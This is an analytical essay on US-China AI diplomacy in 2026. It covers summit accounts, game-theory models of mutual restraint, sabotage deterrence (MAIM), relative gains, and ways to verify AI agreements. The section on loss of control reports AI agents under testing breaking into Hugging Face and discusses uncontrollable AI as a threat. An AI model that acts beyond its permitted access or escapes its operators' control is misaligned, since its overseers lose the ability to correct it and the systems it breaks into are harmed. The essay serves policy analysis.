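Trump told NBC in an interview that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish them, which goes further than his words. Trump also said that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", so by his account they agreed on very little. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so his remark may show that his view has softened.

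China's official account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention guardrails. According to the report, Xi said the countries should strengthen coordination on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump, it reports, called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The report records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not say that the plan will cover AI.

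Bessent gave the third account to CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

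These are quite different commitments. If a commander orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets, the last version allows it because a human launched the operation, while the first would require a human to take part in each decision to strike.

Xi's call for human control is compatible with the pledge Bessent described, and Xi may well have agreed to it at the meeting. But China's report of the meeting contains no pledge about military AI. In 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons, so readers could compare the two versions. Only the American side has described this pledge, in a television interview, so Chinese officials could later deny having made it without contradicting their own published account.

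The presidents also passed up an obvious chance to extend the 2024 principle to Russia. Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen that day, and the three issued a declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That would have been a natural place to affirm human control over nuclear weapons, but the declaration does not mention AI. It was unambitious in every respect, and Putin said that it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

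It is still unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the Americans may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised exchange. Neither China's report of that conversation nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. If officials held a separate round that month, it received very little publicity.

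### The record beside the 2014 announcement

The 2014 joint announcement contained three numerical targets, dates for meeting them, a commitment to the global climate agreement due in 2015, and a phrase that other governments later adopted. The table shows whether each understanding on AI contains equivalents of these four elements.

| Understanding | Who has described it | Quantity | Date | Link to a worldwide agreement | Wording others could adopt |
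|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets, November 2014 | Both, in one text | Three targets | 2025 and 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Both, separately | None | None | None | Yes |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both, separately | None | November 2026, for a meeting | None | No |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both, separately | None | None | None | Not before they define "incident" |
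| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | United States | None | None | None | No |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | United States | None | None | None | Only once they settle on one version |

The lack of numbers matters little for human control over nuclear weapons, which is a rule that a country either keeps or breaks. The incident channel, however, would benefit from a number, such as a deadline in hours for reporting an incident. Without one, a government could stay silent for a month without breaking any promise.

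The only date the two governments have set on AI is for a meeting. The dates in the 2014 climate announcement gave other governments and domestic critics something to hold the two countries to, and let observers say a decade later that the United States had missed its target. If the AI dialogue goes badly, critics could show at most that a meeting did not happen, and even that has proved hard to establish.

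On the third test, the difference between the climate and AI cases is larger than the table shows. Obama and Xi disagreed about how a climate agreement should divide the work between rich and poor countries, but they both wanted an agreement and said so in the text. Trump and Xi have not mentioned a worldwide agreement on AI, and the American government has said that the dialogue must not lead to one.

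Wording is the strongest part of the AI record. The 2024 sentence is short, both governments have published it, and any other nuclear state could repeat it. Such a phrase has spread before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The five recognised nuclear powers adopted the line together in January 2022, and Trump, Xi and Putin used it again in Shenzhen. Going from two countries to five took just over 36 years. The phrase "national circumstances" went from Beijing to the Paris Agreement in thirteen months, but a climate negotiation was already under way.

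The comparison with November 2014 may be a little unfair, since the AI talks are much younger than the climate talks were by then. They look more like the climate talks in 2013, when the United States and China had a working group but no joint targets. The public record could also be misleading now, as it was for most of 2014.

But by the end of 2013 Obama and Xi had already agreed to work on phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and their negotiators were preparing for a conference in Paris with a fixed date. The AI talks have no equivalent of either. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit would be a good place for a joint announcement that others could follow, because the leaders of most large economies will be there. However, Stan reports that the United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

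## Whether each country is endangered by the other's AI

The two governments may have promised each other so little on AI because neither expects to gain much from the other's restraint. Global warming harms both the United States and China, whichever country burns the coal. It is less obvious that a powerful Chinese AI system endangers Americans, or an American one the Chinese, unless someone uses it to attack. According to this objection, AI lacks mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side could suffer grave harm from the other's actions and cannot protect itself alone. If so, the 2014 announcement is a poor model for an AI agreement, because Obama and Xi were responding to a danger their countries shared.

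### From missile defence to carbon dioxide

The idea of mutual vulnerability comes from nuclear strategy. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. American strategists came to think that this made war less likely, since neither side could gain by striking first. Missile defences threatened to upset this balance, because a country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might risk a first strike, and the rival would probably build more missiles to get through.

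When President Lyndon Johnson proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each of them to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, far too few to stop a full attack. Both governments had agreed to leave most of their own people exposed. The two countries had been vulnerable to each other's missiles for years before both governments would base an agreement on that vulnerability, and even then either could hope that new technology would end its own. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

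Climate change makes countries vulnerable to each other even when none of them intends harm. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. No country can shield itself from another's emissions, although sea walls and air conditioning reduce the damage.

Climate change harms countries unequally. Rising seas threaten the whole territory of the Marshall Islands, while the United States and China are large and can afford to adapt. Their leaders have not always believed that their countries were in danger. Donald Trump wrote in 2012 that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. Each country's emissions certainly harmed the other, but how much a government cared depended on who was in office.

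### A simple game

A shared danger is worth bargaining over only if each country's restraint does enough to protect the other. A simple game shows how much protection is enough. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

Suppose that the United States and China each decide whether to hold back, for example by delaying a new model until it passes safety tests. A country that holds back gives up 1 unit of benefit, but lowers its own risk by *a* and its rival's risk by *b*, measured in the same units. If only one country holds back, its net gain is *a* − 1. If both hold back, each gains *a* + *b* − 1, and if neither does, each gains 0.

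| Case | *a* | *b* | Result of holding back alone | Result for each if both hold back | Result if only the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts anyway | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| A bargain pays | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Nothing to bargain over | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

When *a* is above 1, a country holds back regardless of what its rival does, and a joint announcement only coordinates the two. China's promise to peak its emissions around 2030 looks like an example, because smog and energy security gave it reasons of its own to burn less coal. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons does too, if each government would have kept humans in charge of the weapons anyway.

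When *a* is below 1 but *a* + *b* is above 1, neither country will act alone, yet both gain by acting together. "The other side won't stop" is then a real reason for doing nothing, and a deal can remove it. However, each country would do better still if its rival alone held back, since it would get 0.6 instead of 0.2. Announcing two pledges together does not remove that temptation, but facing the same choice every year may. If each country gives up restraint for good once the other cheats, cheating brings 0.6 once and then nothing, while keeping the promise brings 0.2 every year. Keeping the promise is worth at least as much if a country values each year's result at two thirds or more of the previous year's. This only works if each can tell when the other has cheated.

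When *a* + *b* is below 1, both countries lose by holding back together, and no amount of diplomacy will make the deal attractive.

In the table, *a* is 0.6 whether or not a bargain is worthwhile. The cases differ only in *b*, the protection that one country's restraint gives the other. The claim that AI lacks mutual vulnerability means that *b* is small, and whether that is true depends on the danger. In a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish three dangers: loss of control over an AI system, its misuse by terrorists and other third parties, and its deliberate use by a rival state.

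### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The developer's own country might well suffer first, but software can reach computers anywhere. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR confirmed in an investigation. The break-in at an Australian government portal a month earlier shows that such failures can cross borders. Neither incident caused harm grave enough to establish mutual vulnerability. They are better evidence that developers can lose control of their systems than of how bad the results would be.

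In the worst case, a system far more capable than people endangers everyone and nobody can switch it off. The game above is too simple for this case because it assumes that the benefits of each country's restraint add up. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a disaster, restraint by one country achieves much less while the other continues development.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each country that goes ahead has an even chance of causing a disaster that hits both. If both go ahead, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If one stops, it falls to 50 per cent, and if the other stops too, it falls to zero. The second country to stop therefore removes twice as much risk as the first. If each country loses 3 in a disaster and, as before, loses 1 by stopping, a country that stops alone is 0.25 worse off on average, but one that stops after its rival has stopped is 0.5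 better off.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so an announcement like the one in 2014 could achieve a great deal. Each president would only have to convince the other that he meant it. But this depends on both governments thinking the danger is high. If they put it at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, the second country's restraint is worth hardly more than the first's, and the simpler game describes the situation well enough.

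It also matters which country each government expects to lose control of its AI. If American officials trust American engineers and think Chinese ones are reckless, they will see a large benefit in Chinese restraint and hardly any in their own. Chinese officials may believe the reverse. Both governments would then agree that loss of control is a serious danger but still have no deal to make.

### Misuse by third parties

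Criminals and terrorists can use whichever model suits them, and where it was trained matters little to the victim. Several countries experienced this in 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and that many of the breaches probably involved AI. In early December the FBI warned that AI-enabled attacks had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

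The British agency said that attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. This suggests that restraint by either country would help the other. China could control the release of its companies' most capable open-weight models, and the United States could require its companies to check more carefully who uses their models. Either measure would make hospitals in the other country somewhat safer.

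However, the agency also said that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A country that can protect itself in this way is exposed but not vulnerable in the strict sense. In May, Bessent said that the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks patch weaknesses that new models might find, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. For cybercrime at its present level, better defences may be easier to achieve than a bargain with Beijing, and they also work against attackers who use models from elsewhere.

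Biological weapons make a stronger case. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems with a virologist's skills could make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. A contagious disease released in one country would soon reach the other, and a government cannot remove its population's vulnerability to a disease the way a bank patches its software. The case is also more speculative, since the evidence from 2026 concerns computers.

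### Deliberate use by the rival

If the danger is that China will use AI against the United States, slowing American development could make Americans less safe, which would make *a* negative in the game. With *a* at −0.3, for example, *b* would have to exceed 1.3 for joint restraint to be worthwhile.

In nuclear arms control, a country gives up some of its own strength in return for a larger reduction in the threat from its rival. Military AI could therefore create mutual vulnerability in the original, nuclear sense, provided each country expects to stay exposed to the other. Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on a human role in military decisions, which would fall into this category.

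A government that expects a decisive lead in AI expects its vulnerability to end. It hopes AI will protect it as a perfect missile shield would have in 1972. Winning then seems so important that the other dangers hardly count. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow". Taken literally, this means that the United States should refuse a slowdown that made a Chinese lead even slightly more likely, despite a large reduction in the risks of accidents and terrorism.

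A reasonable argument for this is that if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a country a few months behind might never catch up. A government can recover from a cyberattack or a misbehaving AI agent, but might not recover from permanent military inferiority.

But the argument assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If it doesn't, the leading country may be the first to have an accident. The argument also requires considerable confidence about who will win. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes both countries as vying for a decisive advantage, but they cannot both get it. A government that gave itself a 60 per cent chance of winning would still have a strong interest in limiting what the winner could do.

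Finally, the losing side would have to stand by and watch.

### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that sees its rival close to dominance through AI to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. Since both the United States and China could do this, neither could safely make a bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

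A state could sabotage a rival's AI projects secretly at first, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as an example of rivals protecting their mutual vulnerability. If they are right, even a government that worries only about the rival state has a reason for restraint.

Threats of sabotage can force restraint on two countries that don't otherwise benefit from it. In the game, when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, holding back leaves a country 0.4 worse off than carrying on, whatever its rival does. If carrying on provokes sabotage that lowers its payoff by more than 0.4, holding back becomes the better choice. Both countries would then hold back and end up with −0.3 each, which is worse than if neither had held back or threatened the other. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks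 and Khoja (2025) argue that an undisturbed race isn't an available alternative, because no superpower would stay passive while its rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They conclude that the practical choice is whether to make the threats of sabotage more stable.

The two governments wouldn't have to fear the same thing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a state might threaten sabotage because it feared either a rival's power or the rival losing control of its AI. The paper mentions several precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research. These are good evidence that states will sabotage a dangerous project, but weaker evidence of mutual deterrence. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Germany was already at war with the Allies, so sabotaging their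 projects was much less risky than attacking a Chinese data centre would be.

Critics mostly doubt that the threat would work in time. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, and so must know how far it has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, is not hostile to the threat's aim, but its *Refining MAIM* identifies another assumption: there must be some recognisable stage of progress at which an attack would still prevent systems smarter than humans. Nobody has shown where that stage lies, and two governments could easily place it differently.

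*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is partly sympathetic to deterrence by threat of sabotage, because it slows both countries' work, whereas a race speeds it up. But sabotage could lead to war, and in the longer term AI may improve surveillance and security until secret sabotage no longer works. Each side could then threaten only missile strikes, and would have to choose between a major attack and doing nothing.

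The precautions that keep terrorists from stealing a model would also keep out a rival's agents. A government worried about misuse wants its companies to have excellent security, while MAIM requires that a rival still be able to sabotage the project. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by limiting missile defences, but those defences were only for stopping missiles.

Other critics reject the scheme outright. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that it has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two countries choose, at least one could gain by changing its own. If that is right, the threats would not produce a stable standoff, and each side would keep having reasons to strike or press on. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the parallel with nuclear deterrence.

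Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a rival would take some action before accepting permanent inferiority. This makes a quick, uncontested victory less likely than some American officials seem to assume. But the threat of such action is a poor substitute for the vulnerability that climate change creates, because unlike the harm from carbon dioxide, it depends on the rival's spies, nerve and judgement about when to attack.

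### What the two governments say they fear

American officials talk most about China. In June 2026, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Two days later Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Before his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails (*'Under human control'*, 2026).

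The Americans do recognise some shared dangers. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said talks would look for ways to keep "nonstate actors" from getting the most powerful models, according to the news site Semafor. This is the clearest American statement that misuse is a danger to both countries. Some conservatives would go further, such as Mark Beall, who writes in Townhall that the two countries should keep competing but set guardrails on a narrow set of risks, namely weaponisation and runaway AI.

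Yet Bessent also said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He expected to put American practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". That sounds more like a country setting terms from the lead than one that needs its rival's help. His November speech on the dialogue was more cooperative, but he still warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", The Straits Times reported.

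Chinese leaders speak about loss of control much more openly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi also told Trump in September that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

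MIRI collected these statements to show that China would be willing to cooperate, so they are not a representative sample. In the same July speech, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as the German broadcaster DW reported, and warned of "new historical injustices". These remarks express a fear that the United States will shut out China and poorer countries. The Associated Press report also quotes China accusing the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

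Both governments have reasons to choose which fears they mention. China is behind at the frontier, so international rules that slowed the leader would suit it. Trump's warnings about China are aimed largely at Americans who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development. So it would be unwise to conclude from the two governments' statements that Beijing fears losing control of AI and Washington doesn't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds, said it would require cooperation with China, and also wanted to keep American chip restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry replied by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It evidently saw the proposal at least partly as a threat from a rival, even though Amodei was describing a danger that Xi had raised two months earlier.

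Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents could open up "political space" just by admitting that AI is a danger to each of them. On the analysis above, this modest step would be useful, because restraint to prevent loss of control is worthwhile only if each government believes the other takes the danger seriously. The September promise to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits" is the closest they have come to this admission in a text both governments published, but it names no specific risk.

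## Whether security rivalry makes restraint too costly to promise

A government that fears its rival's AI may still refuse to restrain its own, because AI is also a source of power. Armies can use it to choose targets, and intelligence agencies can use it to break into foreign networks and sort through what they steal. Companies can use it for work they would otherwise hire people to do. Camp and Bachman (2025) observe in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that countries increasingly regard leadership in AI as essential to overall technological dominance.

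A country that delays a frontier model gives up whatever the model could have done for its soldiers, spies and companies, and might never make up the lost time. It can't easily give up only the dangerous uses, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Neither president had to give up anything like this in 2014. A country that promised to burn less coal lost some cheap energy, but its rival did not gain a weapon, and China's solar and battery companies benefited from the change.

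The two countries would also disagree about what counts as equal restraint. Because the United States is ahead, China has a reason to reject a freeze at today's level, which would preserve the American lead, and the United States has a reason to reject a slowdown at the frontier, which would let China catch up.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect states to resist limits on advanced AI unless they can trust that other states are complying too. They thought fear of falling behind was already leading American and Chinese lawmakers to back away from stricter rules. Both governments have regulated AI anyway, but neither has promised to slow down.

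### Relative gains

Political scientists argued about this problem in the last years of the Cold War. Liberal institutionalists held that states could cooperate without a world government as long as each gained. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) gave the realist answer that a state also cares who gains more, because nothing stops a partner from using its gains in a later war. A state's gain compared with its rival's is called its relative gain.

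Grieco expressed the idea as a formula. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth V − K(W − V) to the state, where K measures how much it minds the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that this is milder than Grieco's prose, in which a state rejects a deal if its partner gains more. For example, if a state would gain 25, its partner would gain 60, and K is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts.

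Lieshout also thought that Grieco had forgotten to ask what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. An AI system that nobody could control would be such an enemy, provided both governments believed the threat was real.

How much relative gains matter depends partly on how many states are competing. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states but matters much less among several, since two states that cooperate can both gain on the rest. This weakens the argument that an AI agreement should be easier to reach than a climate agreement because American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models. A deal between two main players is simpler to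 negotiate, but each also has a single rival to measure itself against.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face. In its model, states want only their own gains, but they have to worry about a rival's gains if the rival could benefit from using them to attack. They worry less if war is too destructive to be worth fighting. On this reasoning, nuclear weapons should make the United States and China fairly relaxed about who gains more from AI, unless they expect AI to make those weapons useless. Much of the disagreement about restraint is therefore about whether a decisive lead is possible.

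Grieco, Powell and Snidal later debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about a gap in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows.

### Adding the rival's payoff to the game

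The game in the previous section ignored relative gains. We can include them by subtracting *k* times the rival's payoff from a country's own. (This *k* is a weight, unrelated to the number of states in a k-group.) At *k* = 0 a country cares only about its own result, and at *k* = 1 it counts a unit gained by the rival as equal to a unit it loses itself. Apart from a change of scale, this is Grieco's formula with *k* = K/(1 + K). His K of 1 corresponds to a *k* of 0.5, and *k* approaches 1 only as K goes to infinity.

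Take the case in which a bargain pays, where *a* and *b* are both 0.6. If both countries hold back, each gets 0.2 and sees its rival get 0.2, which is worth 0.2 − 0.2*k*. A country that cheats gets 0.6 and leaves its rival with −0.4, which is worth 0.6 + 0.4*k*. Suppose again that cheating ends cooperation for good, and let *w* be the weight a country gives to each round compared with the one before. Keeping the promise for ever is worth (0.2 − 0.2*k*)/(1 − *w*). This is at least as good as cheating if

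*w* ≥ (0.4 + 0.6*k*) / (0.6 + 0.4*k*).

If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheater collects twice, and *w*² has to reach that value instead of *w*.

| *k* | Both hold back | Cheating, per round | Weight needed if the rival notices after one round | Weight needed if the rival notices after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

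At *k* = 1 the two countries' interests are exactly opposed, so holding back together gains them nothing. At *k* = 0.5 a deal is possible but fragile. The weight *w* reflects both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. At *k* = 0.5, even a perfectly patient government would cheat if it saw more than a 1 in 8 chance, each round, that one side was about to win the race. If cheating went unseen for two rounds, a chance of about 1 in 15 would be enough.

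A country that cares strongly about relative gains can even reject restraint that it would otherwise choose for itself. When *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.3, a country that holds back alone gains 0.2 and gives its rival 0.3. Because it weights its rival's gain by *k*, holding back is worth 0.2 − 0.3*k* to it. If *k* is above two thirds, the country drops a precaution that makes it safer because the precaution helps its rival more.

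Fear of a shared disaster makes restraint much easier to sustain. In the assurance game, each country that goes ahead has an even chance of causing a disaster for both. A country still prefers to hold back if its rival does, even without the threat of future punishment, as long as *k* is no more than one third. Snidal similarly found that relative gains hinder cooperation less when the original situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game shown in the table.

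Patience can also make a deal harder to reach. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states that value the future highly are more likely to keep an agreement, but also more likely to hold out for better terms, because the terms will affect them for a long time. Governments argued over the climate firewall for two decades. A government patient enough to keep an AI agreement may also wait years for terms it likes, while its companies continue developing AI.

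### How soon cheating would show

The same formula gives the longest time cheating can go undetected before it becomes worthwhile. For a country that values next year at 0.9 of this year, the limit is almost four years at *k* = 0, about 15 months at *k* = 0.5 and five months at *k* = 0.8, so countries that are more anxious about each other need to catch cheating sooner.

Governments can check carbon emissions slowly with little risk to their security. Most carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, so outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its mining, imports and power generation, and satellites can detect the plumes of large power stations. Official figures may still be badly wrong. In 2015, revised Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported, but this underreporting had not made any other country militarily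 weaker.

Detecting a violation by monitoring the atmosphere takes years too. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, rose after 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019, after which emissions fell. The cheating did some damage, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol still had time to respond.

AI developers work much faster. They can train a frontier model in months and release it in a day. Anyone can see a public release, but a company or an army may use a model privately long before its release.

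In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verifying an AI agreement into three jobs: checking that known chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could do the first two. Inspectors could cut the power to a data centre if monitoring failed, and new chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. China's efforts to build its own chip industry could gradually weaken this control over chip production.

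Hidden chips are the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site by the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, that would give the same computing power:

- A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts that it was tested on.
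- A site with 1,000 uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. The same program missed all four of the sites below 10 megawatts.
- A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government secretly running a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

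A secret site with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, in about a month. This rough estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that developers use 40 per cent of that capacity. With 10,000 chips, the run would take more than nine months. An inspector who found the site afterwards would be too late, because the owners could already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

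Checks inside declared data centres look much more promising. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that can detect this rhythm when an operator claims to be only running finished models for users. Over a long training run, it caught most attempts at concealment within a day. But each country would have to let the other put meters in its data centres, and would have to trust the readings.

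Even good controls on chips would leave AI research largely unmonitored. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to devise about half the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Cheating would eventually become easier to detect, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on more chips.

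Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking on large-scale AI development, which they think could work largely independently of one another. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and ordinary spying. The technical methods need considerable research before they could stop a determined state from evading them. Governments could start using the other methods fairly soon, but with less certain results.

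Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments could also often make up for missing verification technology by letting inspectors visit data centres. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for inspections at the request of a party that suspects a violation, and has the United States and China each run their own checks. This would bring Chinese inspectors into the buildings where American companies keep their most valuable models. Neither government has suggested it would accept anything similar.

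For now, the two countries can check promises about what their companies publish or sell far better than promises about what they train. If China promised that no company would release an advanced open-weight model before the government had tested it, Americans would notice an untested release within days. But they would largely have to trust China to keep a promise to train models more slowly.

### Chip controls and distillation

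The Trump administration tightened its controls on AI chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule of 16 November was meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will also need licences, because the US government thinks the chips might end up in China.

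The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department. Six days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of sharing testing methods with China. He presumably saw no contradiction between cooperating with China on safety and restricting the chips it needs to compete.

The timing is only limited evidence of the administration's priorities. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, so the rule may have been partly a bargaining move. The Commerce Department was also under pressure at home over chip smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over foreign chip sales, which suggests that the decision did not reflect a single ranking of advantage and cooperation. Still, the administration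 could have waited a week if it had been worried about the AI dialogue.

China promised to respond to new US curbs on AI chips and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext, Stan reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026). Xi still met Trump, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to test the two countries' truce after the summit.

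Something similar happened during the secret climate talks. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber security. The climate negotiators carried on, but hacking and emissions were separate subjects, so a dispute over one didn't have to stop progress on the other. Chip controls and an AI agreement, however, both concern how fast China can develop AI, so Chinese officials will probably see any American proposal for a joint slowdown as another attempt to hold their country back, as they seem to have seen Amodei's.

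Chip controls could also give the two governments something to trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use its chips, it might replace some broad bans with narrower rules. China would then gain from accepting inspection, and American companies would sell more chips. The November rule moves in the opposite direction, although it already distinguishes between uses by exempting the systems of online retailers and social media companies.

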